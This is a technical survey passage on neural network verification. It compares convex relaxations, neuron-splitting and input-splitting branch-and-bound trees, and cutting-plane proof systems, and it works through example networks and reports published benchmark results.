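$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

Four more ReLUs then compute the output |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The input (−1, −1) gives u = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives u = (0, 2). No input gives u = (1, 1), because the two weighted sums would have to add up to 2, and their total is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. But (1, 1) is the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), so every convex region that contains all attainable values of u also contains (1, 1). The relaxations of later layers cannot exclude this point, since they must be valid at every point the earlier relaxations allow. The output at u = (1, 1) is 0, so even the strongest layerwise relaxation gives a lower bound of at most 0, while the true minimum is 1.

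The incompleteness theorem shows that this error can be arbitrarily large. For every input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point, and every number T, some network has a minimum over the region that exceeds the strongest layerwise lower bound by at least T. Up to rescaling, the network in the proof has one input x between −1 and 1, computes v₁ = x + 1 and v₂ = ReLU(x), and outputs 2T|v₁ − 1| + 2T|v₂ − 1/2|. The ends of the interval give v = (0, 0) and v = (2, 1), so a convex relaxation must also include their midpoint (1, 1/2). The output there is 0, but on the interval itself it never falls below T.

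But a large error at the root does not imply a large tree. Suppose we split this network on the neuron ReLU(x) (again a calculation made here). In the inactive leaf, v₂ = 0, so the second term alone equals T. In the active leaf, v₁ − 1 and v₂ both equal x, so the output is 2T(x + |x − 1/2|), which is at least T. Triangles are enough to prove both bounds, because only their lower sides matter. The tree therefore has two leaves however large T is, whereas the cancelling pairs contribute an error of only 1/2 each and require 2ⁿ leaves. The size of the tree depends on how many separate decisions are needed to remove the error, which cannot be determined from the root bound alone. For the same reason, we cannot infer how large the trees for trained networks must be from the gap that Salman and colleagues measured on them.

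Convex relaxations remain incomplete when they treat several consecutive layers jointly. A relaxation that covers all L layers is exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem. Mao and colleagues prove that covering any fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is not enough. They take the network from the earlier proof and, between the part that computes v and the part that uses it, insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of jointly treated layers spans both parts. Versions of these theorems also hold for smooth activation functions such as the logistic sigmoid and tanh.

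### Adding neurons or dividing the inputs

Mao and colleagues give two ways to make the strongest layerwise relaxation exact. One is to add neurons that do not change what the network computes. If the output y has true minimum m and true maximum M on the input region, two extra ReLUs can clip it:

$$c(y) = m + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - m) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - M).$$

Clipping does not change the network's output on real inputs. For every y, ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M) lies between 0 and M − m. Both bounds are linear inequalities in the outputs of the two added neurons, so a joint relaxation of those neurons includes them. The relaxed output therefore stays between m and M, however loose the bounds are in the rest of the network.

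This is circular as a verification method, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge, because building the clipped network requires the exact bounds. It does not yield a short proof either. A proof about the clipped network applies to the original one only if both compute the same function, and showing this requires proving that y stays between m and M, which is what the proof was meant to establish. The theorem shows that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by some network that the relaxation bounds exactly. The triangle relaxation can do this for far fewer functions. Mao and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network computing the maximum of two inputs has exact triangle bounds.

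The other remedy is to divide the input region into convex pieces. If the image of each piece is still a convex polytope after every layer, the layerwise relaxation is exact on each piece. Some neurons may remain unstable in such a piece, so branch-and-bound can stop splitting earlier with joint relaxations than with triangle relaxations. Mao and colleagues prove that joint relaxations never need more pieces. They state in their abstract that the number is strictly lower, but their general theorem only proves "less than or equal". The two numbers are equal, for example, when a network has no unstable neurons.

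They count pieces differently from the way proof complexity counts leaves. Their measure is the largest number of leaves over all branching orders, not the smallest, and the procedure with triangles may close a leaf only when every neuron in it is stable, even if its bound is good enough earlier. The difference is large in their own example, a network that computes the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1 step by step:

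$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_{k+1} = x_{k+1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(y_k - x_{k+1}).$$

Mao and colleagues count 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces with the triangle relaxation and one piece with the joint relaxation. We calculate that a much smaller tree is possible with the triangle relaxation. To prove that the output is at most 1, we first split on the last neuron. If it is inactive, the output is x_d, which is at most 1, and the leaf closes with all other neurons still unstable. If it is active, the output equals that of the previous step, and we split on the neuron before it. The finished tree has d leaves, so for d = 20 it has 20 leaves, compared with 524,288 pieces.

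The maximum network therefore shows that a joint relaxation can protect a verifier from a bad branching order but, unlike the cancelling pairs, it does not show that triangle proofs must be long. A tighter relaxation closes every leaf that a looser one closes, so it cannot make the smallest tree larger.

### Fewer subproblems at a higher price

A smaller tree saves time only if the tighter bounds do not take too long to compute at each node. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues tested this in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) with MN-BaB, a verifier that adds multi-neuron constraints to a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors. With these constraints, MN-BaB needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer subproblems to prove the same bound on the output than it did without them.

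Their results for two image classifiers with the same architecture show the effect. Network B was regularised more strongly than network A and is easier to verify. Each network was tested on 100 CIFAR images, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 1/255. After attacks, at most 75 images could still be robust for network A and 71 for network B. The rows with splitting use the same established branching heuristic.

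| Network | Splitting | Multi-neuron constraints | Images verified | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 30 | 0.4 |
| A | no | yes | 39 | 13.2 |
| A | yes | no | 42 | 247.1 |
| A | yes | yes | 47 | 212.8 |
| B | no | no | 58 | 0.7 |
| B | no | yes | 61 | 4.1 |
| B | yes | no | 61 | 78.3 |
| B | yes | yes | 63 | 65.5 |

Without splitting, adding the constraints makes a run on network A take 33 times as long and verifies 9 more images. With splitting, adding them verifies more images and reduces the mean time by 14% on A and 16% on B, far smaller reductions than those in the number of subproblems. Ferrari and colleagues note, in comparing branching heuristics, that runs that hit the time limit dominate such means. A new branching heuristic that uses the constraints, combined with a correction for the computation each split requires, raised the number of images verified on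 network A to 55, with a mean time of 170.7 seconds. On the easiest benchmark networks, the extra precision brought no net benefit, and an older verifier based on mixed-integer programming did slightly better than MN-BaB.

*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) reduces the computation by treating only two or three neurons from one layer jointly. To derive each inequality, the method computes a bound for every phase combination of those neurons and keeps the weakest, which is valid in all of them. The same kind of local case analysis settles a cancelling pair. Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou and used it only before the first split. After that, Marabou computed its bounds with DeepPoly, a standard single-neuron propagation method.

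The test used 344 robustness queries on six MNIST networks with various activation functions, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query. Marabou solved 202 queries when it used DeepPoly from the start, 301 with the partial method, and 94 with a full variant that derived joint inequalities for nearly all neurons. The mean times over solved queries were 751, 619 and 4,622 seconds, respectively, but each mean covers a different set of queries. The full variant did best on one network, where it solved all 36 queries while the partial method solved 29 and DeepPoly 10. On many easy queries DeepPoly alone was fastest, because the extra inequalities took time to compute and weren't needed to solve the query.

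The counts of solved queries do not measure proof size directly, because they include queries that end in a counterexample. The subproblem counts for MN-BaB are a closer measure, but like the certificate sizes measured for Marabou, they give only upper bounds on the size of the smallest tree.

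## When is splitting neurons cheaper than splitting inputs?

Verifying the cancelling-pair network requires a tree with 2ⁿ leaves, whether the verifier splits neurons or inputs. On other networks, neuron-splitting and input-splitting trees can differ exponentially in size, and either can be smaller.

### What a child gains from each split

A neuron split gives each child one new inequality, s ≥ 0 or s ≤ 0, and replaces the neuron's triangle with an exact equation. If the neuron is in the first layer, s is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the inequality cuts the box along a slanted plane. In deeper layers, s depends on the outputs of other neurons, so the inequality restricts the inputs only through those neurons' relaxations.

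An input split moves one end of one input's interval. This narrows the range of weighted sums throughout the network, so many triangles can shrink at once, though no neuron need become exact. Bunel and colleagues count this as an advantage of input splitting, because a neuron split may not improve the bounds in the layers before that neuron. They also point out that fixing a neuron's phase can leave a child with no inputs in it, which never happens when a verifier only halves boxes.

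When a verifier solves the triangle linear program in each case, splitting can't make the bound worse. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove this for one hidden layer in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, and note that a badly chosen split may not improve the bound. Faster methods don't always have this guarantee. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that the propagation method α-CROWN can return looser bounds after a neuron's interval tightens, because it then replaces the ReLU with a different line.

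In a neuron-splitting tree, the verifier can also prove the neuron bounds once at the root and reuse them in every leaf's certificate. Input splitting tightens the relaxation only through new bounds, so a leaf that uses the upper side of a neuron's triangle relaxation usually needs its own proof of that neuron's bounds.

### When the splitting stops

Neuron splitting ends at the latest when every neuron's phase is fixed, but input splitting has no such limit. Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, observe that the relaxation is exact on a box if every neuron keeps one phase there. But if a slanted phase boundary crosses a box, it still crosses some of the smaller boxes after a cut. Those boxes can be verified only if the relaxation error falls below the margin.

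A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 shows how much depends on the margin. (The calculations in this and the next two subsections are made here and not taken from a publication.) Let

$$s = x_1 + x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s) - s.$$

The output is always 0. But on a box where s ranges from −l to u, with l and u positive, the triangle relaxations allow y to reach lu/(l + u) at s = 0.

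Suppose the property is y ≤ 0, so the margin is zero. Finitely many boxes must cover the diagonal s = 0, so some box contains two points of the diagonal, (t, −t) and (t + δ, −t − δ) with δ > 0. That box also contains (t + δ, −t), where s = δ, and (t, −t − δ), where s = −δ. Its relaxation error is therefore at least δ/2, so it cannot close. No finite input-splitting tree can therefore prove the property, although a single neuron split can.

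If the property is y < ε instead, a finite tree exists, but no leaf can contain two diagonal points whose first coordinates differ by 2ε or more. When 1/ε is a whole number, the diagonal has 1/ε + 1 points spaced this far apart, and each needs its own leaf. The tree therefore needs at least 101 leaves for ε = 0.01, and more than a billion for ε = 2⁻³⁰, a threshold that takes about 30 bits to write down. So an input-splitting tree can be exponentially larger than the statement it proves, even with only two inputs and two unstable neurons.

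### A network that favours neuron splits

With more inputs, the tree is large even when the property holds by a comfortable margin. Let s be the sum of n inputs, each between −1 and 1, with n even. Keep the same output y, and let the property be y < 1. At the root, s ranges from −n to n, so the relaxation allows y = n/2, which is 10 for n = 20.

Let a and b be the relaxed values of ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), and suppose we split on the neuron ReLU(s). In the active child, a = s, so y = −b and a violation would need −b ≥ 1. Adding b ≥ 0 gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. In the inactive child, a = 0, so a violation would need −b − s ≥ 1, and adding b ≥ −s gives the same contradiction. Neither child needs another split, so the tree has two leaves for every n.

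**Splitting inputs.** Consider the input vectors whose coordinates are all −1 or 1 and sum to zero. There are C(n, n/2) of them, since half the coordinates must be 1. Suppose one box contains two different vectors of this kind, and let D be the set of coordinates where they differ. The vectors are negatives of each other on D and equal elsewhere. Since both sum to zero, the coordinates in D sum to zero in each vector, and so do the remaining coordinates. D therefore has at least two elements.

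The box also contains the two vectors obtained by setting all coordinates in D to 1, or all of them to −1, and leaving the others unchanged. Their sums are |D| and −|D|, so s ranges at least from −2 to 2 on the box. The relaxation error is then at least 2·2/(2 + 2) = 1, and the box cannot close. Each closed leaf therefore contains at most one of the C(n, n/2) vectors, so the tree has at least C(n, n/2) leaves. This bound is 184,756 for n = 20 and approximately 2ⁿ/√(πn/2) for large n.

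For n = 2 the bound is exact. Cutting x₁ at 0 leaves s between −1 and 2 in one child and between −2 and 1 in the other, and the error is 2/3 in both. For n = 20 the smallest tree may be much larger than the bound. Cutting every input into 11 equal pieces is enough, because s then varies by at most 40/11 within a box and the error stays below 1. This takes 11²⁰ (about 7 × 10²⁰) boxes.

Even a tighter relaxation of each neuron is too loose to verify the boxes. The convex hull that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use for a neuron and all its inputs contains the midpoint between the vectors with sums |D| and −|D|. At that midpoint, s = 0, but the hull allows a = |D|/2, which is at least 1, together with b = 0.

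Using the assumed violation to tighten bounds helps. If s ranges from −r to r, the triangles bound y above by (r − |s|)/2, so a violation requires |s| ≤ r − 2. Repeating this step n/2 times reduces the range to s = 0 and closes the root without splitting. Adding the outputs of two copies of the network with separate inputs prevents this. As with two undecided cancelling pairs, the bounds do not shrink while both copies have an error of at least 1. Input splitting still needs at least C(n, n/2) leaves, while four are enough for neuron splitting.

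The pair ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s) causes trouble here only because the output subtracts one from the other. Bunel and colleagues use the same pair in a running example with two inputs between −2 and 2, but their output is −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s). The task is to show that this output stays above −5. The triangles give a lower bound of −4, which is the true minimum, so no split is needed.

### A network that favours input splits

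The reverse happens when one input affects many neurons that are otherwise independent. Take an input x₀ between −1 and 1 and 100 further inputs v₁, …, v₁₀₀ between −1/2 and 1/2, and let

$$s_i = x_0 + v_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(s_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s_i) - s_i\bigr).$$

The output is again always 0, and the property is y < 40. At the root every sᵢ ranges from −1.5 to 1.5, so each pair has an error of 0.75 and the relaxation allows y = 75.

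**Splitting inputs.** We split x₀ at 0. In the upper half, every sᵢ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the error per pair falls to 0.5 · 1.5/2 = 0.375. The lower half is symmetric. Both children have a bound of 37.5 and close, so the tree has two leaves.

**Splitting neurons.** Suppose the decisions leading to a leaf settle the signs of k of the sums. These decisions hardly restrict x₀, because each vᵢ can offset it. For example, when x₀ = −1/2, setting vᵢ = 1/2 still satisfies sᵢ ≥ 0. Every value of x₀ between −1/2 and 1/2 therefore remains possible, and each undecided sum still ranges at least from −1 to 1, with an error of at least 1/2. The all-zero input satisfies every decision, and there the relaxation allows y to reach at least (100 − k)/2. The leaf can close only if this is below 40, which requires k ≥ 21.

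Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign signs to the 100 sums determines a path through the tree to one leaf. A leaf that closes has settled at least 21 signs, so at most 2⁷⁹ assignments lead to it. The tree therefore has at least 2²¹ = 2,097,152 leaves. With n pairs and the threshold 0.4n, the same argument gives more than 2^(n/5) leaves, while input splitting needs only two. As with the cancelling pairs, tightening bounds with the assumed violation weakens this lower bound by at most a factor of 2.

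A verifier may also mix the two kinds of split in one tree. Suppose we multiply the output of the 20-input network from the previous subsection by 40 and add it to the output of this one, keeping the threshold of 40. Both lower bounds still apply, so a tree that splits only inputs needs at least 184,756 leaves and one that splits only neurons needs at least 2,097,152. A tree that splits one neuron and then cuts x₀ once in each child proves the property with four leaves.

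### Few inputs and many neurons

The second network has 101 inputs. At a fixed depth, neuron splitting can do this badly only if the number of inputs grows, because a network with few inputs has relatively few linear regions, the pieces of input space on which every neuron keeps its phase.

With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, the phase boundaries are n planes in d-dimensional space. They divide the space into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) regions, which for fixed d grows like nᵈ rather than 2ⁿ. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) extends the count to deeper networks. A network with h hidden layers of at most n neurons has on the order of n^(hd) regions, and an algorithm can list them layer by layer. Within each region, the sums in the next layer are linear functions of the input, so their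 phase boundaries are again planes and divide the region further. Solving one linear program per region and output constraint then decides the property. The total time is n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the algorithm's input.

This algorithm can be turned into a neuron-splitting tree, though the paper does not do this. The construction goes through the neurons layer by layer. All earlier phases are fixed by the time it reaches a neuron, so a linear program can determine whether that neuron takes both signs on the current region. If it does, the tree splits on it. If not, the tree stores the multipliers that prove the neuron's sign. Every leaf is then a different linear region, and its linear program is exact. For a fixed depth and a fixed number of inputs, neuron-splitting trees of polynomial size therefore always exist, provided the format lets a leaf derive neuron bounds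 from earlier splits. In this setting, input-splitting trees cannot be exponentially smaller than neuron-splitting trees, but they can be exponentially larger, as the two-input example with a tiny margin shows.

These polynomials are often too large to be useful in practice. ACAS Xu networks, the collision-avoidance networks from the earlier certificate measurements, have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Fifty hyperplanes divide five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, and six layers give at most the sixth power of that number, about 2 × 10³⁸. This bound is far smaller than the 2³⁰⁰ phase combinations, but still far larger than the proofs that Marabou found for these networks.

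*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, by Ferlez and Shoukry, contains an earlier result of this kind for two architectures. The time to verify a network with one hidden layer is polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. The same holds for two-level lattice networks, which compute several linear functions of the input, take minima over chosen groups of them, and output the largest minimum. For lattice networks, the useful planes are those on which two of the linear functions are equal. The order of the functions is fixed within each region between these planes, so the network outputs the same function throughout the region.

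Every ReLU network can be translated into a lattice network that computes the same function, but this does not make deep networks easy to verify, because the lattice network can be exponentially larger. Ferlez and Shoukry point to deep networks in which the number of different linear functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a lattice network needs parameters for each of these functions.

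Froese and colleagues show that a better algorithm is unlikely to avoid having d in the exponent. They consider the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k mutually connected vertices, one of each colour. From the graph they build a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. The network's maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such vertices exist, and at least 1 lower if they don't. A fast algorithm for networks with few inputs would therefore solve the graph problem quickly when there are few colours.

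This is impossible under the exponential time hypothesis, the unproved assumption that no algorithm decides the satisfiability of all formulas with n variables and three literals per clause in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. Under this assumption, verification at a fixed depth takes time at least n^(cd) for some constant c > 0, so enumerating regions is essentially optimal. The assumption also implies that the exponent must grow with the depth when the number of inputs is fixed, even at one.

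Froese and colleagues' lower bounds apply to every algorithm, but they concern running time, not proof size. The separations in the two previous subsections, by contrast, require no unproved assumption but hold only for one kind of tree.

### Branching heuristics in experiments

Bunel and colleagues compared both kinds of split in 2020 on 188 ACAS Xu properties. Their best method split inputs. It estimated with a fast bound how much cutting each input would help, and cut the most promising one. It solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex, which splits neurons, solved 79.3% within two hours. Most of this difference does not come from the kind of split. A plain version that always cut the longest side of the box performed about as well as a neuron-splitting version with the same bounding method. On a subset of 20 properties, the better choice of input reduced the number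 of nodes about tenfold compared with the plain version. (Reluplex also used a different linear programming solver, probably a slower one.)

Input splitting did worst on TwinStream, a set of 81 small synthetic networks with 5 to 25 inputs, whose weighted sums within a layer are highly correlated. All the properties in this set are true, and a mixed-integer solver, which branches on phases, proved the most of them. Bunel and colleagues explain that with such correlations, fixing one neuron's phase can sharply change the bounds of others. The sum-of-inputs network is an extreme case, since fixing the phase of ReLU(s) also fixes that of ReLU(−s).

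They also tested two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs. Input splitting solved only some of the easy properties. The best method overall split neurons, choosing them by a score computed for all neurons in one backward pass through the network, though the mixed-integer solver did slightly better on the hardest properties of the smaller network. But the version that always split the first unstable neuron and recomputed every bound by linear programming solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds.

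These results are counts of solved properties, while Rubies-Royo and colleagues report the sizes of their input-splitting trees on ACAS Xu. They compared two rules for choosing which input to cut. The older rule uses bounds on the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Their new rule uses shadow prices, the rates at which the optimum of a linear program changes when a constraint moves. A linear programming solver returns these rates with the solution, and the verifier uses them to estimate how each possible cut would change the bounds of all neurons. It then picks the cut that should leave the least relaxation overall. The table lists the properties the verifier proved, with nodes summed over the networks.

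| Property | Networks | Nodes with gradient rule | Nodes with shadow prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 5,241 | 4,541 |
| 3 | 42 | 464 | 164 |
| 4 | 42 | 84 | 82 |
| 5 | 1 | 491 | 369 |
| 6 | 1 | over 1,808 (no proof in 3 hours) | 1,210 |
| 9 | 1 | 947 | 737 |
| 10 | 1 | 105 | 63 |

The shadow-price rule did worse on property 8, with 245 nodes against 95, but that run ended in a counterexample, so its tree is not a proof. The trees for property 1 have about 100 nodes per network, far fewer than the 13,000 leaves in Marabou's average proof. This suggests that input splitting suits networks with five inputs. The comparison is rough because the two sets of properties differ, and because Rubies-Royo and colleagues recomputed the neuron bounds by linear programming in every box, which takes more computation per node but closes each node sooner.

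All these rules are estimates because, as Anderson and colleagues prove, finding the partition with the smallest relaxation error is NP-hard when the number of parts is limited. The difficulty must come from choosing several neurons together, since a verifier choosing a single split in a network with one hidden layer can try every neuron and solve two linear programs for each.

Davis and colleagues' lookahead method selects 10 or 15 promising neurons, simulates splitting each one and then one more neuron below it, and keeps the candidate whose simulated children show the most progress. In Marabou, progress means the number of other neurons that become stable. If *a* neurons become stable in one child and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), which favours balanced splits. The simulations take a lot of computation, so the verifier runs them only near the top of the tree, where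 a bad choice would be repeated in many branches.

On the NAP benchmark, Marabou solved 30 of 235 queries without lookahead and 47 with it, using an established neuron score as its base heuristic. On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, lookahead with a different base heuristic raised the number solved from 82 to 94 of 120. The gains on digit classifiers were small, and some counts fell slightly. In α,β-CROWN, a verifier that runs on graphics processors, proofs that required branching ran 15% to 24% faster on average with lookahead, but the verifier solved only two more instances. Davis and colleagues report solved instances and times but not tree sizes, so it is unclear how much smaller the trees became.

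Lookahead in Marabou can also shorten a proof by adding lemmas, which no choice of neuron to split can do. If a simulated split shows that another neuron is active in both children, that neuron is active in the parent too, and Marabou fixes its phase there as a lemma. Proving the lemma takes a small case distinction, which a plain tree would repeat wherever it used the fact. On the computer-systems benchmark, with the established score as base heuristic, Marabou solved 80 queries with or without these lemmas, but the mean time was 114.9 seconds with them and 147.6 seconds without.

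## How much do cutting planes shorten proofs?

Marabou's lookahead lemmas save space because each fact appears once in the proof, whereas a plain tree would prove it again in several branches. A cutting-plane proof consists entirely of such reusable facts. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that every integer solution of a problem satisfies but some fractional solutions violate. To use cuts on a ReLU network, we must first describe the network with integer variables.

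### A phase variable for each neuron

We have already met the encoding that mixed-integer solvers use for an unstable neuron with input s, output z and bounds l ≤ s ≤ u. It adds a phase variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge s, \qquad z \le u\,\delta, \qquad z \le s - l\,(1-\delta).$$

If δ = 1, the fourth inequality becomes z ≤ s. Together with z ≥ s this gives z = s, and z ≥ 0 then gives s ≥ 0, so the neuron is active. The third inequality becomes z ≤ u, which holds anyway. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0 this gives z = 0, and z ≥ s then gives s ≤ 0, so the neuron is inactive. The fourth inequality becomes z ≤ s − l, which holds anyway. The constants u and −l are just large enough to make an inequality redundant in the phase where it should not apply. The usual solver term for such constants is "big M". If δ may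 take fractional values, the four inequalities allow the whole triangle again.

### Rounding a bound down

Suppose every point of the relaxation satisfies δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1.7. In an actual solution, δ₁ and δ₂ are integers, so their sum is at most 1. The inequality δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1 is called a Chvátal–Gomory cut. In general, if the relaxation implies that an integer combination of integer variables is at most b, we may round b down. *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* (Fleming, Pitassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the proof system built on this step, called Cutting Planes. A proof is a list of inequalities. Each one is given, is a combination of earlier ones with non-negative multipliers, or comes from dividing an earlier one and rounding. The list ends in a contradiction such as 1 ≤ 0, and its size is the number of lines. In a ReLU encoding, inputs and neuron outputs can be any real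 numbers, so their terms must cancel before we can round.

Here is an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 (its numbers are chosen for illustration). Three neurons are each active only near one corner of the box:

$$s_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5, \qquad s_2 = -x_1 + x_2 - 1.5, \qquad s_3 = x_1 - x_2 - 1.5.$$

Each sum ranges from −3.5 to 0.5. The output is y = z₁ + z₂ + z₃, and the property is y ≤ 0.6. The triangles allow y = 1 at x = (1, 1), where the true output is 0.5.

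For each neuron, z ≥ 0 and the fourth inequality of the encoding imply s + 3.5(1 − δ) ≥ 0. We add this for the first two neurons and use s₁ + s₂ = 2x₂ − 3 ≤ −1:

$$3.5\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2) \le 7 - 1 = 6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta_1 + \delta_2 \le \tfrac{12}{7} \approx 1.71.$$

Rounding gives δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, so the two neurons are never active together. The same steps give a similar cut for each of the other two pairs. Adding the three cuts gives 2(δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃) ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding again gives δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ ≤ 1. Since each zᵢ is at most 0.5δᵢ, the output is at most 0.5 and the property holds.

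One split on the first neuron would also prove this if the verifier recomputes its bounds, so the cuts save little here. But the saving grows with the number of variables. *Complexity of branch-and-bound and cutting planes in mixed-integer optimization - II* (Basu, Conforti and colleagues, 2021) studies the same last step with n variables, where n is odd and twice their sum is at most n. A single cut shows that the sum is at most (n − 1)/2. Branching on one variable at a time produces a tree of size 2^((n−1)/2), which is over a million for n = 41. But the cut has to be long, because any cut with at most (n − 1)/2 variables already holds on the whole cube and removes nothing.

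### A short proof for the cancelling pairs

Basu and colleagues define a split disjunction as a choice between "an integer combination of integer variables is at most b" and "it is at least b + 1". Every integer solution satisfies one of the two. An inequality that follows from the relaxation in both cases therefore holds for all solutions, and we can add it as a split cut without branching.

The cancelling-pair network has the output Σ(ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(−xᵢ) − xᵢ), which is always 0, and the property y < 1/4. We saw that every tree that splits neurons needs 2ⁿ leaves. For one pair, write x for the input, a for the relaxed value of ReLU(x), b for that of ReLU(−x), and δ for the phase variable of the first neuron. With l = −1 and u = 1, the encoding contains a ≤ δ and a ≤ x + 1 − δ. (This calculation and the next lower bound are made here.)

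- If δ ≤ 0, then a ≤ 0. Adding b ≥ −x gives a − b − x ≤ 0.
- If δ ≥ 1, then a ≤ x. Adding b ≥ 0 gives a − b − x ≤ 0 as well.

So a − b − x ≤ 0 is a split cut. It removes the point x = 0, a = 1/2, b = 0, which made the triangle relaxation too loose. Summing the n cuts gives y ≤ 0, so a violation y ≥ 1/4 would imply 0 ≥ 1/4.

Each case combines three inequalities, and the final sum combines n cuts with the assumed violation, so the complete proof has 7n + 1 multipliers, all equal to 1. For n = 20, this is 141 multipliers, compared with a tree of 1,048,576 leaves.

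The tree uses the same two-case argument for every pair, but must repeat it in each case it has already opened. After the split on x₁, both children need an argument about x₂, and all four grandchildren need one about x₃. The argument about x₂₀ appears 2¹⁹ = 524,288 times, and the copies differ only in assumptions about other pairs, which the argument never uses. The cut does not depend on those assumptions, so a proof can store it once and use it everywhere.

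### Branching on several variables at once

A tree can also branch on a split disjunction instead of turning it into a cut. *Stabbing Planes* (Beame, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) made this a proof system. Each internal node has an integer vector a and an integer b. One child gets the inequality a·δ ≤ b − 1 and the other gets a·δ ≥ b. The slab between them contains no integer points, so discarding it loses no integer solutions. At each leaf, a Farkas certificate shows that the inequalities collected along the path contradict the original ones. Splitting a single neuron is the special case where a·δ is one phase variable.

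In Basu and colleagues' example with 41 variables, branching on whether the sum is at most 20 or at least 21 finishes the proof in two leaves. The first leaf gives the bound we wanted to prove, and the second contradicts the given inequality.

Beame and colleagues use the same idea to show that Stabbing Planes can simulate Cutting Planes. The tree imitates a rounded cut by branching on the cut and its integer opposite. The opposite side is empty because the relaxation had already excluded it before rounding, so it closes immediately. The tree continues on the other side, where it can use the new inequality. A proof with L cuts becomes a path with L closed leaves along it and a last leaf at the end. Beame and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising, since trees normally cannot reuse intermediate results. This tree can reuse a cut because the rest of the proof lies below the node that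 introduced it.

Neither system helps with the cancelling pairs. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations of input signs sets all phase variables to 0 or 1 and leads to one leaf of a Stabbing Planes tree. If two combinations led to the same leaf, its linear inequalities would also hold at their midpoint, where both phase variables of some pair equal 1/2. Setting every input to 0, this pair's a to 1/2 and all other neurons to 0 would then satisfy the encoding and give y = 1/2, so the leaf could not close. The tree therefore has at least 2ⁿ leaves, again assuming that neuron bounds come only from the box and the branchings. A proof with L Chvátal–Gomory cuts yields a tree with L + 1 leaves, so it needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 cuts.

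Chvátal–Gomory cuts can express only facts about phases, but the fact that settles a pair relates a, b and x, so being able to store facts is not enough.

This also shows where a theorem of Basu and colleagues stops applying. The theorem says that a proof with L split cuts can be turned into a tree of at most 3L nodes that branches on split disjunctions. The tree branches on the cut and its opposite, then refutes the opposite side with the split disjunction that produced the cut. But the theorem assumes that all variables are integers. The cut a − b − x ≤ 0 contains real variables, so its opposite is a − b − x > 0 rather than a − b − x ≥ 1, and the tree has no split disjunction that corresponds to it.

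### From trees back to cuts

Beame and colleagues conjectured that Cutting Planes cannot simulate Stabbing Planes in return. They proposed the Tseitin formulas, which encode inconsistent parity conditions on a graph, as a separating example. Stabbing Planes refutes these formulas in quasi-polynomial size, meaning n raised to a power of log n, which is more than any polynomial but less than exponential. Fleming and colleagues report that Dadush and Tiwari later found quasi-polynomial Cutting Planes proofs for them too, by translating the Stabbing Planes proof trees.

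Fleming and colleagues extended the translation to every tree with small coefficients. Let F be an unsatisfiable propositional formula in clause form with n variables. If F has a Stabbing Planes refutation of size s in which no coefficient exceeds c in absolute value, then it has a Cutting Planes refutation of size

$$s\,(cn)^{\log_2 s}.$$

This bound is at most quasi-polynomial in n if s and c are. But for n = 100, c = 10 and s = 1,024, it is already about 10³³. The theorem compares growth rates and does not give a practical way to convert proofs.

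The construction starts at the root, which branches into a·x ≤ b and a·x ≥ b + 1. Suppose the left subtree is the smaller one. The proof cuts the left child into slices on which a·x equals b₀, b₀ + 1, and so on up to b, where b₀ is the largest integer that bounds a·x from below on the whole polytope. When the slices are removed in this order, each one is a face (a flat piece of the boundary) of what remains. A lemma by Schrijver turns cuts that refute a face into cuts for the whole polytope, so a chain of cuts can remove the slices one after another. The proof needs a copy of the left subtree for every slice. Within the unit cube there are at most about cn slices, so larger coefficients can require more copies. Because the copied subtree is at most half the size of the whole, this multiplication by cn happens at most log₂ s times along any path.

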